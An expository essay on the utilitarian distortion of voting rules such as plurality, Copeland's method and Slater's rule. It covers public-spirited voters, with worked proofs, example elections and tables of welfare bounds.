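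The loss can be unlimited even when the winner is some voter's first choice. With three alternatives, a Condorcet winner is always somebody's first choice. If nobody ranked the winner c first, everyone who preferred c to a would rank b first, and everyone who preferred c to b would rank a first. Both groups would have to be majorities, which is impossible because they share no voters. Now suppose that 50 voters rank the alternatives acb, 50 rank them bca and one ranks them cab. Then c beats both rivals by 51 to 50. If the last voter values all three equally and everyone else values only their favourite, c has a social welfare of ⅓ and a has 50⅓, a ratio of 151. Adding voters equally to the two large groups makes the ratio as high as one likes.

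#### Unequal stakes are a separate problem

Flanigan and colleagues prove that requiring utilities to sum to 1 has the same effect on distortion as allowing any utilities and weighting each vote by the sum of that voter's utilities. They also consider other weights, such as each voter's highest utility. Weighting votes by highest utility gives plurality a distortion of m, the number of alternatives, even when utilities are otherwise unrestricted. The winner's supporters hold at least 1/m of the total weight, and their weight equals the utility they get from the winner. No alternative's welfare can exceed the total weight, so none can have more than m times the winner's welfare. They also prove that no deterministic rule can do better, whatever measure of stakes is used to weight the votes.

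They also find that knowing the stakes doesn't help most deterministic rules. The four-alternative election shows why it can't help Copeland's method or Slater's rule. All three voters have the utilities 0.99, 0.01, 0 and 0, though for different alternatives, so both measures of the stakes give the voters equal weight and c still wins. The loss here comes from nobody caring much about their second choice, rather than from some people caring much more than others, as in the housing example.

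### Why plurality has a finite guarantee

Plurality can't elect c in the four-alternative election, because c has no first places. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) show in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* that plurality's distortion under unit-sum utilities is at most m². With n voters and m alternatives, the average alternative has n/m first places, so the plurality winner has at least that many. Each voter's utilities average 1/m, so their favourite is worth at least 1/m to them. The winner's social welfare is therefore at least n/m². No alternative's welfare can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m².

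We can roughly halve this bound because a\* can't have more first places than w. The voters who rank neither of them first give a\* at most 1/2 each, because they like something else at least as much. The maximum ratio is then m²/2 + 1. Plurality comes arbitrarily close to this ratio when first places are almost equally divided, w's supporters are indifferent between all alternatives, and everyone else ranks a\* first or values it as highly as their favourite.

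No deterministic rule can do much better. Anshelevich and colleagues credit this result to Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*. A short proof in Shah's lecture slides, *Voting IV*, extends the four-alternative election to m alternatives. There are m − 1 equal groups, each with a different favourite, and everybody ranks c second. If the rule elects c, the distortion is infinite, as before. If it elects one of the favourites, suppose that this alternative's supporters value everything at 1/m, while all the other voters split their utility equally between their own favourite and c. The winner's social welfare is then n/(m(m − 1)), and c has nearly n/2 when there are many groups. The exact ratio is

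$$\frac{m(m-2)}{2}+1.$$

With ten alternatives, every deterministic rule therefore has a distortion of at least 41, and plurality's is 51. Both bounds grow in proportion to m² when m is large, which is why the literature describes plurality's distortion as "of order m²" and as the best possible for deterministic rules. It is the best possible only up to a constant factor, so another rule may still have a somewhat lower distortion. In the four-alternative election, electing a would limit the ratio to 5, while electing c leaves it unlimited.

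Caragiannis and Procaccia also asked whether plurality would work better if voters followed an instruction other than "vote for your favourite". If the instruction always turns the same utilities into the same vote, the distortion is still at least of order m². But the loss nearly disappears in large electorates if each voter chooses at random, voting for each alternative with probability equal to the voter's utility for it. An alternative's expected number of votes then equals its social welfare. With 300 voters in the four-alternative election, c would get about 3 votes and each of the others about 99. Caragiannis and Procaccia had in mind cooperative software agents that would follow such an instruction, such as a team of Mars rovers with limited bandwidth. Human voters would have good reason to vote for their favourite every time.

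### Disagreement over what the results mean

These results appear to count against Copeland's method and Slater's rule. Under unit-sum utilities, an alternative is certain to have positive utility for a voter only if that voter ranks it first. Both rules can elect an alternative that hardly any voters rank first, so neither has a useful welfare guarantee.

Gkatzelis and colleagues build this into a rule called Pruned Plurality Veto. It removes every alternative whose share of first places is below a small threshold proportional to 1/m, then chooses among the rest by a different method. In the four-alternative election, it would remove c in the first step. The rule's distortion under unit-sum utilities is of order m², because every remaining alternative has enough first places for the argument about plurality to apply.

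Other researchers see the results as a reason to doubt the model. Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that plurality discards most of the information in the rankings and suffers from the spoiler effect, where similar alternatives split their supporters' votes and let another one win. It seems odd that such a rule is optimal while Copeland and Borda have no guarantee. According to Alipour and Goyal, such counterintuitive findings have limited distortion's influence on the design of practical voting systems.

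In an example from the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, three candidates, Red, Purple and Blue, run for office. 45% of voters rank Red first and Purple second, 25% rank Purple first, and 30% rank Blue first and Purple second. Plurality elects Red, although Purple would win head-to-head contests against Red with 55% of the vote and against Blue with 70%.

Under unit-sum utilities, Red has the better guarantee, because electing Red can't give a ratio above 4, while electing Purple can give 6.4. But Purple's worst case requires the Red and Blue voters to get nothing from their second choice. If all voters instead get the same share of their utility from their second choice and the rest from their first, Purple has the highest social welfare of the three whenever that share is more than two sevenths. This holds however the Purple voters rank the other two.

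The same is true of the election with m − 1 groups. If voters divide their utility between their first and second choices, c is the best alternative whenever it gets more than 1/m from each voter. With four alternatives, c is a bad winner only if voters give their second choice less than a quarter of their utility, which is less than they give the average alternative. This can happen, for example when each voter has a personal stake in a single alternative, but the situation is rather special and becomes more so as the number of alternatives grows.

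#### Ratios and absolute losses

This conclusion also depends on measuring the loss as a ratio. The loss can instead be measured as regret, the difference between the social welfare of a\* and that of w. In the election with m − 1 groups, only one group prefers any given favourite to c, so electing c can lose at most 1/(m − 1) of all the utility. With eleven alternatives, that is a tenth. Electing one of the favourites can lose 45%, because the other nine groups may value c as highly as their own favourite. Measured by regret, the Condorcet winner is therefore much the safer choice in this election, even though its distortion is infinite. Caragiannis and colleagues studied both measures for rules that select several alternatives, and the rules based on regret did better in their experiments.

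Lotteries give another reason for caution. If one ignores the ballots and draws one of the m alternatives uniformly at random, the expected social welfare is the average over all alternatives. This average is at least 1/m of the highest welfare, so the distortion is at most m for any utilities. With ten alternatives, this bound is 10, while every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 41 under unit-sum utilities. A low distortion therefore limits the loss in the worst case, but it doesn't show that a rule makes good use of the ballots in other cases.

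Shah defends distortion as a measure because it requires few subjective assumptions. Even if every alternative has a bad worst-case ratio, the one with the lowest ratio is still in a sense the best choice, given how little one can infer from the rankings. This argument is reasonable when nothing is known about the utilities, but it is a less convincing reason to prefer plurality to Copeland's method when there is some reason to think that voters value their second choices.

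Much of the later work therefore changes the assumptions. Alipour and Goyal add noise to the way voters turn utilities into rankings, and Flanigan and colleagues assume that voters give some weight to the common good.

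## How much can the winners lose when voters give some weight to the common good?

Flanigan and colleagues proved, in their model of public-spirited voting, that if every voter gives at least some fixed weight to the common good, Copeland's method and Slater's rule can lose only a limited amount of welfare, regardless of the utilities or the number of alternatives. The limit is very high when the weight is small.

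In the model, each voter i has a level of public spirit γ_i between 0 and 1, and ranks the alternatives by

$$v_i(x)=(1-\gamma_i)\,u_i(x)+\gamma_i\,\frac{\operatorname{sw}(x)}{n}.$$

Here u_i(x) is the voter's own utility for x, and sw(x)/n is the average utility of all n voters. A voter with γ_i = 0 ranks by personal utility alone, as in the previous sections, and one with γ_i = 1 ranks by social welfare alone. Public spirit changes the ballots, but the winner is still judged by social welfare, which remains the sum of the personal utilities.

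In the Cambridge housing example, accepting the proposal gives an average utility of 10 and rejecting it gives 0.9. A homeowner with public spirit γ values rejection at 1 − 0.1γ and acceptance at 10γ, so the homeowners prefer acceptance once γ is above about 0.1. In the four-alternative election where everybody ranked c second, c has an average utility of 0.01 and each of the others has 0.33. If every voter gives the average a weight of just over 3%, they all rank c last.

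These are easy cases because the differences in welfare are huge compared with what the majority has at stake. A majority with more at stake may still vote against the common good.

### The key lemma

When voters have public spirit and b is much better for them on average, a voter will rank a above b only if they personally gain a good deal from a. The ranking therefore gives some information about the size of that voter's utility, whereas a voter without public spirit may rank a above b while getting almost nothing from either.

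Suppose that every voter's public spirit is at least γ, where γ is above 0, and that a share s of the voters rank a above b. The key lemma says that

$$\frac{\operatorname{sw}(b)}{\operatorname{sw}(a)}\le\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma s}+1.$$

To prove it, let A and B be the average utilities of a and b. If B is no larger than A, the ratio is at most 1 and there is nothing to prove, so assume that B is larger. Suppose for now that all voters have the same γ, below 1. For a voter who ranks a above b,

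$$(1-\gamma)u_i(a)+\gamma A\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)u_i(b)+\gamma B\;\ge\;\gamma B.$$

The last step drops the voter's utility for b, which can't be negative. Rearranging gives a minimum for the voter's utility for a:

$$u_i(a)\ge\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(B-A).$$

A share s of the voters have at least this much utility for a, and the rest have at least zero. The average A is therefore at least s times the right-hand side:

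$$A\ge\frac{s\gamma}{1-\gamma}(B-A).$$

The right-hand side is positive, so A can't be zero, and we can divide by A and rearrange to get the lemma. If some voters have more public spirit than γ, the minimum is higher for them, so the result still holds. A voter with γ_i = 1 never ranks a above b when B is larger.

For γ = 1/2 and s = 1/2, the lemma gives a ratio of at most 3, and an election can reach it. Suppose half of the voters have utility 2 for a and 0 for b, and the other half have 0 for a and 6 for b. The average utility is 1 for a and 3 for b, so the ratio is 3. Voters in the first half value a at ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 and b at ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, so they are indifferent and may rank a first. If only a tenth of the voters ranked a above b, the bound would rise to 11.

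### Why the bound is a square

If at least half of the voters prefer the winner w to the best alternative a\*, the lemma applies with s ≥ 1/2. The welfare of a\* is then at most 2(1 − γ)/γ + 1 = 2/γ − 1 times that of w.

But a majority may prefer a\* to w. Because both rules elect uncovered alternatives, there is then some z such that a majority prefers w to z and a majority prefers z to a\*. The lemma limits the welfare of z relative to w, and that of a\* relative to z, by the same factor. Multiplying the two gives

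$$\operatorname{dist}\le\left(\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+1\right)^2.$$

The result still holds when there are pairwise ties, since the lemma requires only half of the voters. Suppose w can't reach a\* in two steps even when a tie counts as a step. Then a\* beats w and everything that w beats or ties with, so a\* has a higher Copeland score than w however many points a tie earns. A similar argument works for Slater's rule.

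| Minimum public spirit γ | Largest ratio if a majority prefers w to a\* | Largest ratio in general |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 39,601 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| about 0.62 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, m, because the argument never involves more than three of them. By contrast, when each voter's utilities sum to 1, the best possible guarantee for a deterministic rule gets worse in proportion to m², and Copeland's and Slater's rules have no guarantee.

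Researchers call this "constant distortion", but the constant can be large. It is 39,601 if voters give the common good a weight of 1%. To guarantee a tenth of the best available welfare, every voter would have to give it a weight of about 48%. The guarantee is therefore useful for a fairly public-spirited electorate, but it shows little more than that the loss is finite when voters are mostly selfish.

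Flanigan and colleagues also construct elections in which each rule comes arbitrarily close to the bound, so the bound cannot be improved. Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues (2025), in *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, proved that every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least the order of m/γ or 1/γ², whichever is smaller. When the number of alternatives, m, is larger than about 1/γ, the distortion of Copeland's method is therefore within a constant factor of the best any deterministic rule can achieve.

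#### Choosing several projects

The guarantee does depend on m when voters choose more than one alternative. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which public projects to fund from a limited budget. Bedaywi and colleagues show that if voters rank the individual projects, every deterministic rule has distortion at least on the order of m/γ. Even when voters are completely public-spirited and all submit the same ranking, that ranking doesn't show whether one expensive project is worth more than several cheap ones.

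If voters ranked every affordable bundle of projects instead, choosing a bundle would be an ordinary single-winner election and the squared bound would apply. But the number of bundles can grow exponentially with the number of projects. Bedaywi and colleagues propose two rounds of voting. Voters first rank the projects, and Copeland's method helps to assemble a limited set of bundles. Voters then rank those bundles, and Copeland's method picks the winner. The distortion again doesn't depend on m, but it is of order 1/γ⁴ because losses from the two rounds multiply. In theory, the second round could require too many bundles to be practical, but in data from 1,244 real elections, a slightly modified version usually needed far fewer bundles than there were projects.

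### Selfish and mistaken voters

The squared bound depends on the least public-spirited voter, so taken literally, a single selfish voter would make it useless. Flanigan and colleagues repair this by leaving selfish voters out of the proof. If a share c of the electorate has no public spirit, at least a share 1/2 − c of all voters are public-spirited and belong to the majority that prefers w to z. The same is true of the majority that prefers z to a\*. Using only these voters in the lemma gives

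$$\operatorname{dist}\le\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma(1/2-c)}+1\right)^2,$$

where γ is now the minimum among the other voters. This holds for any c below one half. If the others have γ = 0.5, the bound rises from 9 with no selfish voters to about 12 with 10%, 25 with a quarter, and 121 with 40%.

The same formula helps when a few voters have very little public spirit rather than none. Suppose that 10% of voters have γ = 0.01 and the rest have 0.5. The original bound uses the lowest γ, which gives 39,601. We can leave the 10% out of the calculation because the proof only requires that their utilities aren't negative, and this lowers the bound to about 12.

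The guarantee no longer holds when selfish voters form a majority, as in the housing example. Homeowners are 90% of the voters there, so the result depends on whether enough of them care about the renters, and the renters' own public spirit makes no difference.

Voters may also be public-spirited but wrong about the facts. Flanigan and colleagues let a voter overestimate their own utility for an alternative by a factor of up to δ, and its average utility by a factor of up to η. If each voter has the same public spirit towards all alternatives, the proof of the lemma leads to a bound of

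$$\left(\frac{2\delta(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+\eta\right)^2.$$

The published bound has η/γ in place of η because it also covers voters who apply more public spirit to some alternatives than to others. This raises the bound even when nobody makes a mistake, from 9 to 16 at γ = 0.5.

The formula also covers underestimates, because multiplying all of a voter's valuations by the same positive number doesn't change how the voter ranks the alternatives. If a voter's estimates of average utility may be anywhere between half and twice the truth, doubling all the valuations gives δ = 2 and η = 4. At γ = 0.5, the bound rises from 9 to 64, so the loss stays finite under moderate errors, but the guarantee is much weaker.

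Voters can be wrong by much more than a factor of two about a minority with a lot at stake. In the housing example, each renter gains 100 from the proposal. With γ = 0.5, homeowners vote to accept if they know this. If they believe that a renter gains less than 19, they vote to reject, and the welfare ratio is about 11, the same as without public spirit. If they overlook the renters completely, they estimate the average utility of acceptance at zero, and their error is larger than any finite factor.

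### More public spirit can worsen a single election

If all voters give the same weight γ to the common good, raising γ can't increase the distortion, or worst-case welfare loss, of any voting rule.

The proof uses the fact that replacing each voter's utilities with their public-spirited values leaves every alternative's social welfare unchanged. Applying a level γ₁ and then a level γ₂ is therefore the same as applying γ₁ + γ₂ − γ₁γ₂ once. For example, applying 0.5 and then 0.2 is the same as applying 0.6. For any election in which voters have γ = 0.6, we can construct a second election in which the voters' personal utilities are the values the first voters would have at γ = 0.5. If the second voters have γ = 0.2, they submit the same ballots as the first, and every alternative has the same welfare in both elections. So any loss possible at 0.6 is also possible at 0.2.

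Real campaigns or discussions would affect some voters more than others. Flanigan and colleagues prove that Copeland's worst case still can't get worse if some voters become more public-spirited and none become less so. The same holds for every rule when there are at most three alternatives, but they don't prove it for Slater's rule when there are four or more.

A single election can still turn out worse. Here is an example with three voters:

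| Voter | Utilities for a, b, c | Ranking when γ = 0.1 | Ranking when γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 20, 0 | bac | bac |
| 2 | 31, 0, 1 | acb | abc |
| 3 | 0, 10, 11 | cba | bca |
| Social welfare | 36, 30, 12 | | |

At γ = 0.1, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, so both rules declare a three-way tie. Suppose the tie-break picks a, the best alternative. At γ = 0.2, the second and third voters rank b above c because b is better for the group. This makes b the Condorcet winner, and the welfare of the elected alternative falls from 36 to 30. Both rules keep electing b until γ is above 5/6, when the third voter ranks a above b.

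The voters' new rankings reflect welfare more accurately, but the correction helps b and leaves the more important comparison, between a and b, unchanged. The tie-break is not essential to the example. If three nearly identical alternatives replace c and form a cycle among themselves, both rules elect a outright at γ = 0.1 and b at γ = 0.2.

Flanigan and colleagues show that no reasonable rule avoids this problem. With three or more alternatives, a reasonable rule never elects one alternative when every voter prefers the same other one. If more public spirit never lowers the winner's welfare under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter. Their proof shows that a rule with both properties must satisfy the conditions of a 1977 impossibility theorem by Muller and Satterthwaite.

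### Can voters know what is good for everyone?

One objection to the model is that voters don't know everyone's utilities. Flanigan and colleagues agree that voters almost certainly don't calculate these values, and doubt that voters could put useful numbers on them. They answer that a rough sense of the common good is enough, because the bound changes gradually as errors grow. This answer is good for small errors but weaker for the housing example, where the majority may have little idea of what the minority stands to lose.

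If people can learn which alternative has the highest welfare, the organiser could learn it too and choose it without a vote. Flanigan and colleagues reply that voters might see this as undemocratic and illegitimate, since in a democracy it is up to them how much weight to give the common good. That is a reason to hold a vote, but the quality of the result still depends on what voters know.

Their practical proposal is deliberation, in which voters discuss the decision and hear how it affects others before they vote. This could increase γ and correct mistakes about welfare. *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?* (Wang, Fishkin and Luskin, 2020) is the most direct evidence they cite for an effect on public spirit. It uses data from Deliberative Polls in Texas, where random samples of people from seven service areas spent a weekend discussing energy choices. Participants filled in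 confidential questionnaires when they were recruited and again at the end of the weekend, by which time they were willing to pay more for renewable energy, for conservation and for making sure that everyone's basic needs were met.

Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern of these changes as increased public spirit, but this is hard to translate into a value of γ. Somebody may be willing to pay more for renewable energy after a weekend of discussion because they care more about others, or because they have learned that it is better for everyone, including themselves. Either change could improve the election result, but only the first is an increase in γ. The study also doesn't establish whether participants reach a γ of 0.1, where the bound is 361, or 0.5, where it is 9.

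Flanigan and colleagues cite other studies that found more egalitarian values and more empathy for members of other social groups after deliberation. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) report that public deliberation was significantly more effective on many of their measures than individual deliberation, in which people think alone, although they think organisers need to find ways to make public deliberation cheaper.

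Cost matters because the guarantee requires more than half of voters to be public-spirited. Citizens' assemblies in Ireland helped bring about constitutional changes on same-sex marriage and abortion, but the electorate decided both by referendum, and very few voters had sat in an assembly. Letting the participants decide instead is also a problem because, as Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* points out, people whose values have changed through deliberation arguably no longer represent the wider public.

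The proposal is more realistic where the same people deliberate and vote. According to Bedaywi and colleagues, deliberation is already common in participatory budgeting, and participants often meet several times. Even there, voters might take the common good to mean something other than the sum of utilities, such as the welfare of whoever benefits least. Flanigan and colleagues leave open whether public spirit still improves the result when voters disagree about what the common good means.

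## How can a majority cycle force both rules to elect a low-welfare alternative?

Copeland's method and Slater's rule can elect a poor alternative w if w narrowly beats several near-identical alternatives, each of these narrowly beats the best alternative a\*, and a\* beats w by a landslide. Both rules count the landslide as a single defeat. Flanigan and colleagues use such elections to reach their squared bound on the two rules' distortion.

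### An election with 100 voters

Suppose that every voter has public spirit γ = 0.5, so neither rule can have a welfare ratio above 9. Let D be a set of duplicates, meaning alternatives that are next to each other in every voter's ranking. All voters value the duplicates equally, and for now it doesn't matter how many there are.

| Voters | Ranking | Utility for a\* | Utility for w | Utility for each duplicate |
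|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 a\* supporters | a\*, w, D | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 49 D supporters | D, a\*, w | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 w supporters | w, D, a\* | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Average utility | | 0.49 | 0.074 | 0.17 |

To check the rankings, take half of each voter's own utility and add half of the average utility:

| Voters | Value of a\* | Value of w | Value of each duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a\* supporters | 0.745 | 0.093 | 0.085 |
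| D supporters | 0.245 | 0.037 | 0.252 |
| w supporters | 0.245 | 0.537 | 0.252 |

The a\* supporters and the w supporters prefer w to each duplicate, so w beats each one 51 to 49. The D supporters and the w supporters prefer each duplicate to a\*, so each duplicate beats a\* 51 to 49. Everyone except the two w supporters prefers a\* to w, so a\* beats w 98 to 2. If a rule elects w, the welfare ratio is 0.49/0.074, or about 6.6.

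In the Cambridge housing example, welfare was lost because a majority outvoted a minority with far more at stake. Here, 98% of voters prefer a\* to w, and a\* is also much better for the electorate as a whole. The two close results are the misleading ones, because w beats the duplicates and the duplicates beat a\*, even though the loser has higher welfare each time.

Only 2% of voters rank w above a\*, so applying the key lemma directly to w and a\* would allow a ratio of up to 51. The ratio stays below 9 only because w beats an alternative that beats a\*.

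### The general formula

The utilities of 1/3 and 1/9 are about as low as they can be without changing the rankings. To see this for any γ between 0 and 1, suppose the w supporters are a negligible share of the electorate and the other two groups each make up half.

The average utility of a\* is then 1/2. A D supporter gets nothing from a\* personally but still values it at γ/2, because of what it does for others. Suppose that D supporters have utility x for each duplicate, so that its average utility is x/2. They value it as highly as a\* if

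$$(1-\gamma)x+\gamma\frac{x}{2}=\frac{\gamma}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

The a\* supporters face the same calculation one step down. They get nothing from the duplicates but value them at γx/2. If they have utility y for w, they value w as highly as a duplicate when (1 − γ)y + γy/2 = γx/2, which gives y = x². The average utilities of a\*, the duplicates and w are therefore 1/2, x/2 and x²/2. Each step multiplies welfare by x, and the ratio between a\* and w is

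$$\frac{1}{x^2}=\left(\frac{2}{\gamma}-1\right)^2.$$

This equals the upper bound. In each step, the voters who prefer the worse alternative get just enough utility from it to prefer it and none from the better one, and the other voters get none from the worse one. The key lemma therefore holds with equality in both steps.

A real election needs a few w supporters to turn the ties into majorities. Let the two large groups each be a share 1/2 − ε of the electorate and the w supporters a share 2ε, with utility W for w. They also have utility x for each duplicate. The exact ratio is then

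$$\frac{1/2-\varepsilon}{x^2(1/2-\varepsilon)+2\varepsilon W}.$$

In the election above, ε is 0.01 and W is 1. The w supporters don't need to like w that much, since W = γ/(2 − 2γ) is always enough to keep the rankings when ε is small. For γ = 0.5, this formula gives W = 0.5, which raises the ratio from 6.6 to 7.6.

As ε shrinks, the effect of W on the ratio disappears. If W is 1 and the groups have 499, 499 and 2 voters, the ratio is 8.7. With groups of 4,999, 4,999 and 2, it is 8.97, and it tends to 9 as the large groups grow. When γ is 0.1, the limit is 361, and even 100 voters can produce a ratio of about 199.

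The construction also works for any larger number of alternatives. If the added alternatives give every voter zero utility, voters rank them last, because all the others have positive average utility. Neither rule then elects an added alternative or changes its choice among the others.

### Why the construction needs duplicates

If D contains only one alternative, the majority graph is a three-way cycle and both rules produce a three-way tie, so whether w wins depends on the tie-break. For example, a tie-break that counted first places would not choose w, which has two first places while each of the others has 49.

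Duplicates break the tie in favour of w. Each extra duplicate gives w another victory and a\* another defeat, although no voter has changed their mind about w or a\*. Three duplicates that form a cycle among themselves are enough for w to win outright under both rules.

Each voter values the duplicates equally, so may rank them in any order. Suppose 34 of the 100 voters rank them d1, d2, d3, 33 rank them d2, d3, d1, and 33 rank them d3, d1, d2. Then d1 beats d2 and d2 beats d3, both by 67 to 33, and d3 beats d1 by 66 to 34.

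| Alternative | Copeland score | Reversals that make it a Condorcet winner | Further reversals among the others | Slater score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each duplicate | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a\* | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Copeland's method elects w with three victories. Slater's rule also elects w alone. Ranking w first, then the duplicates, then a\* reverses two arrows, the one from a\* to w and one inside D, where any ranking must reverse at least one. An alternative's Slater score is the fewest arrows reversed by any ranking with that alternative on top, so the table accounts for all 120 rankings, including those that place w or a\* between two duplicates.

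More generally, suppose D has k duplicates and no pair is tied. Then w has k victories, a\* has one, and a duplicate has one plus its victories over other duplicates. Copeland's method therefore elects w alone whenever no duplicate beats all the others, and Slater's rule does so whenever k is above 1.

#### Two duplicates

Flanigan and colleagues' main proof for Copeland's method uses two duplicates that tie with each other, which requires an even number of voters. Then w scores 2, a\* scores 1, and each duplicate scores 1 plus the value of a draw. Draws are worth nothing in the proof, so w wins alone. In Llull's version, a draw counts as a victory, so both duplicates would score 2 and tie with w. The cycle of three avoids this problem and also works with an odd number of voters, the case for which Flanigan and colleagues suggest it.

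They say the second duplicate is there to keep a\* out of the uncovered set, but this seems to be a slip. To cover a\*, an alternative would have to beat both a\* and w, and the duplicates that beat a\* all lose to w. So a\* is still uncovered, and w wins because of the scores.

In the proof for Slater's rule, every voter ranks the two duplicates in the same order. If they all rank d1 above d2, the result is the four-alternative majority graph used earlier to separate the two rules. Slater's rule elects only w, while w and d1 tie under Copeland's method. If the tie-break picks d1, the ratio is 2.9 instead of 6.6.

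Their proof compares only the six rankings that place d1 directly above d2. Another six place d1 above d2 with at least one alternative between them. The table gives the number of reversed arrows for each of the twelve.

| Duplicates together | Reversed arrows | Duplicates split | Reversed arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, d1, d2, a\* | 1 | w, d1, a\*, d2 | 2 |
| a\*, w, d1, d2 | 2 | d1, w, d2, a\* | 2 |
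| d1, d2, a\*, w | 2 | d1, a\*, w, d2 | 2 |
| w, a\*, d1, d2 | 3 | d1, w, a\*, d2 | 3 |
| d1, d2, w, a\* | 3 | a\*, d1, w, d2 | 3 |
| a\*, d1, d2, w | 4 | d1, a\*, d2, w | 3 |

The other twelve rankings place d2 above d1. Swapping d1 and d2 removes exactly one reversal, because they have the same results against w and a\*. Each of these twelve therefore has at least two reversals. Only one of the 24 rankings reverses just one arrow, and it ranks w first, so the conclusion of the proof is correct.

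*Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) proves that some Slater ranking always keeps a set of similar alternatives together. A search for one Slater ranking can therefore leave out rankings that split the set, but a search for all of them may not be able to. Alternatives are similar if every alternative outside the set either beats all of them or loses to all of them. Suppose a ranking places outside alternatives between two parts of the set. If at least half of these outside alternatives beat the set, moving them all above both parts does not increase the number of reversals. Otherwise, moving them all below both parts does not increase it.

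But when exactly half of the separating alternatives beat the set, the move may not improve the ranking, so the split ranking can be just as good. The theorem therefore helps to find one Slater ranking but doesn't prove that w is the only winner.

### The landslide counts once

Conitzer's method also gives a simple explanation of why w wins. It replaces a set of similar alternatives with a single one whose arrows count as many times as the set has members. With three duplicates, the election becomes a three-way cycle with these weights:

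| Majority | Votes | Arrows it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| w beats D | 51 to 49 | 3 |
| D beats a\* | 51 to 49 | 3 |
| a\* beats w | 98 to 2 | 1 |

Slater's rule removes the cycle by reversing as few majority results as possible, so it reverses the landslide. Copeland's method also elects w, because w is one reversal away from being a Condorcet winner and a\* is three away. Both rules count how many results must be reversed and ignore how many voters supported each one, so they keep six majorities that depend on two voters and reject the one that 98 voters support.

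The 98 to 2 result is the clearest sign here that w is a bad choice, and a rule that used margins could account for it. Ignoring margins may do little harm in many other elections.

#### Adding alternatives to help w

In this election, somebody can also change the winner by nominating more alternatives. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a standard requirement that rules this out. Adding or removing a duplicate of one alternative should not change whether another alternative wins. Both Copeland's method and Slater's rule violate this requirement here, because a\* ties for first place when D has one member and loses outright when it has three.

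This differs from the spoiler effect. Berker and colleagues illustrate that effect with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, which a Democrat won although two Republicans together had nearly 60% of the vote. In the election above, the duplicates instead harm a\*, because it loses to all of them, and help w, because it beats them all.

Such alternatives can be easy to produce. Berker and colleagues mention votes on drafts of a text, where anyone can submit a near-copy of an existing draft. A supporter of w might turn a three-way tie into a win for w by adding two variants of d, if the three versions of d formed a cycle or the rule was Slater's.

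Exact copies aren't necessary either. Conitzer calls a set of alternatives similar if they all have the same pairwise results against everything outside the set, even when some voters don't rank them together. Both rules depend only on the majority graph, so similar alternatives have the same effect on the winner as duplicates.

### How special the election is

The D supporters value a duplicate at 0.252 and a\* at 0.245, so slightly more public spirit would reverse their preference. If every voter had γ = 0.52 instead of 0.5, with the same utilities, everyone would rank a\* above the duplicates. Then a\* would be the Condorcet winner and both rules would elect it. Any γ between 0 and 0.5 gives the same ballots and the same ratio of 6.6.

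The outcome also depends on the two voters who support w. Without them, w would tie with every duplicate and lose to a\* by 98 to 0, and no version of Copeland's method would elect it.

The utilities don't have to balance so exactly if we accept a smaller loss. Suppose D supporters and w supporters have utility 0.5 for each duplicate, a\* supporters have utility 0.3 for w, and the other utilities stay the same. The average utilities are now 0.49 for a\*, 0.255 for each duplicate and 0.167 for w, which gives a ratio of 2.9. The rankings stay the same for every positive γ up to 0.68. So a ratio close to 9 requires an unusual coincidence, but a loss of about two thirds of the available welfare requires much less exact utilities. Two of the majorities are still very close, though.

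This doesn't change the distortion, but it makes the figure of 9 a poor guide to how much welfare either rule loses in a typical election.

### Why no majority-graph rule can do better

Flanigan and colleagues prove this lower bound for Copeland's method and Slater's rule. A short deduction from their construction extends the bound to every deterministic majority-graph rule, using only three alternatives and no duplicates.

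Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A deterministic rule that uses only the majority graph must elect the same alternative in every election with this graph, whatever the voters' rankings and utilities are. We can therefore see which alternative it elects and then choose an election with this graph in which that alternative has the lowest welfare.

| The rule elects | Role of x | Role of y | Role of z |
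|---|---|---|---|
| x | w | d | a\* |
| y | a\* | w | d |
| z | d | a\* | w |

In every row, w beats d, d beats a\* and a\* beats w, as in the election with 100 voters when D has a single member d. We give the voters the rankings and utilities from that election, with the names changed to match the row. The majority graph is the same in all three cases, so the rule treats them identically and elects w. We can bring the ratio as close as we like to (2/γ − 1)² by making the two large groups larger and choosing the utilities for the given γ.

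The argument works even if the rule doesn't treat the alternatives equally. The rule might always elect the first in the alphabet, or follow some elaborate procedure based on the graph. To extend the argument to more than three alternatives, we again add some that everyone ranks last and values at zero. If the rule elects one of these, the ratio is infinite. Otherwise, the argument is the same as before.

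So if all voters have the same γ above 0 and there are at least three alternatives, no deterministic majority-graph rule has a distortion below (2/γ − 1)². Copeland's method and Slater's rule never exceed this figure, so no rule in this class has a better worst case. A rule that elected the alternative with the fewest victories can do worse, because it could choose one that every voter ranks last and that has no welfare.

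This result shows that no rule based only on the majority graph can improve on Copeland's method. It is narrower but more precise than the lower bound that Bedaywi and colleagues proved for all deterministic rules based on rankings. Their bound leaves open whether a rule that uses more than the majority graph could improve on Copeland's method by a constant factor.

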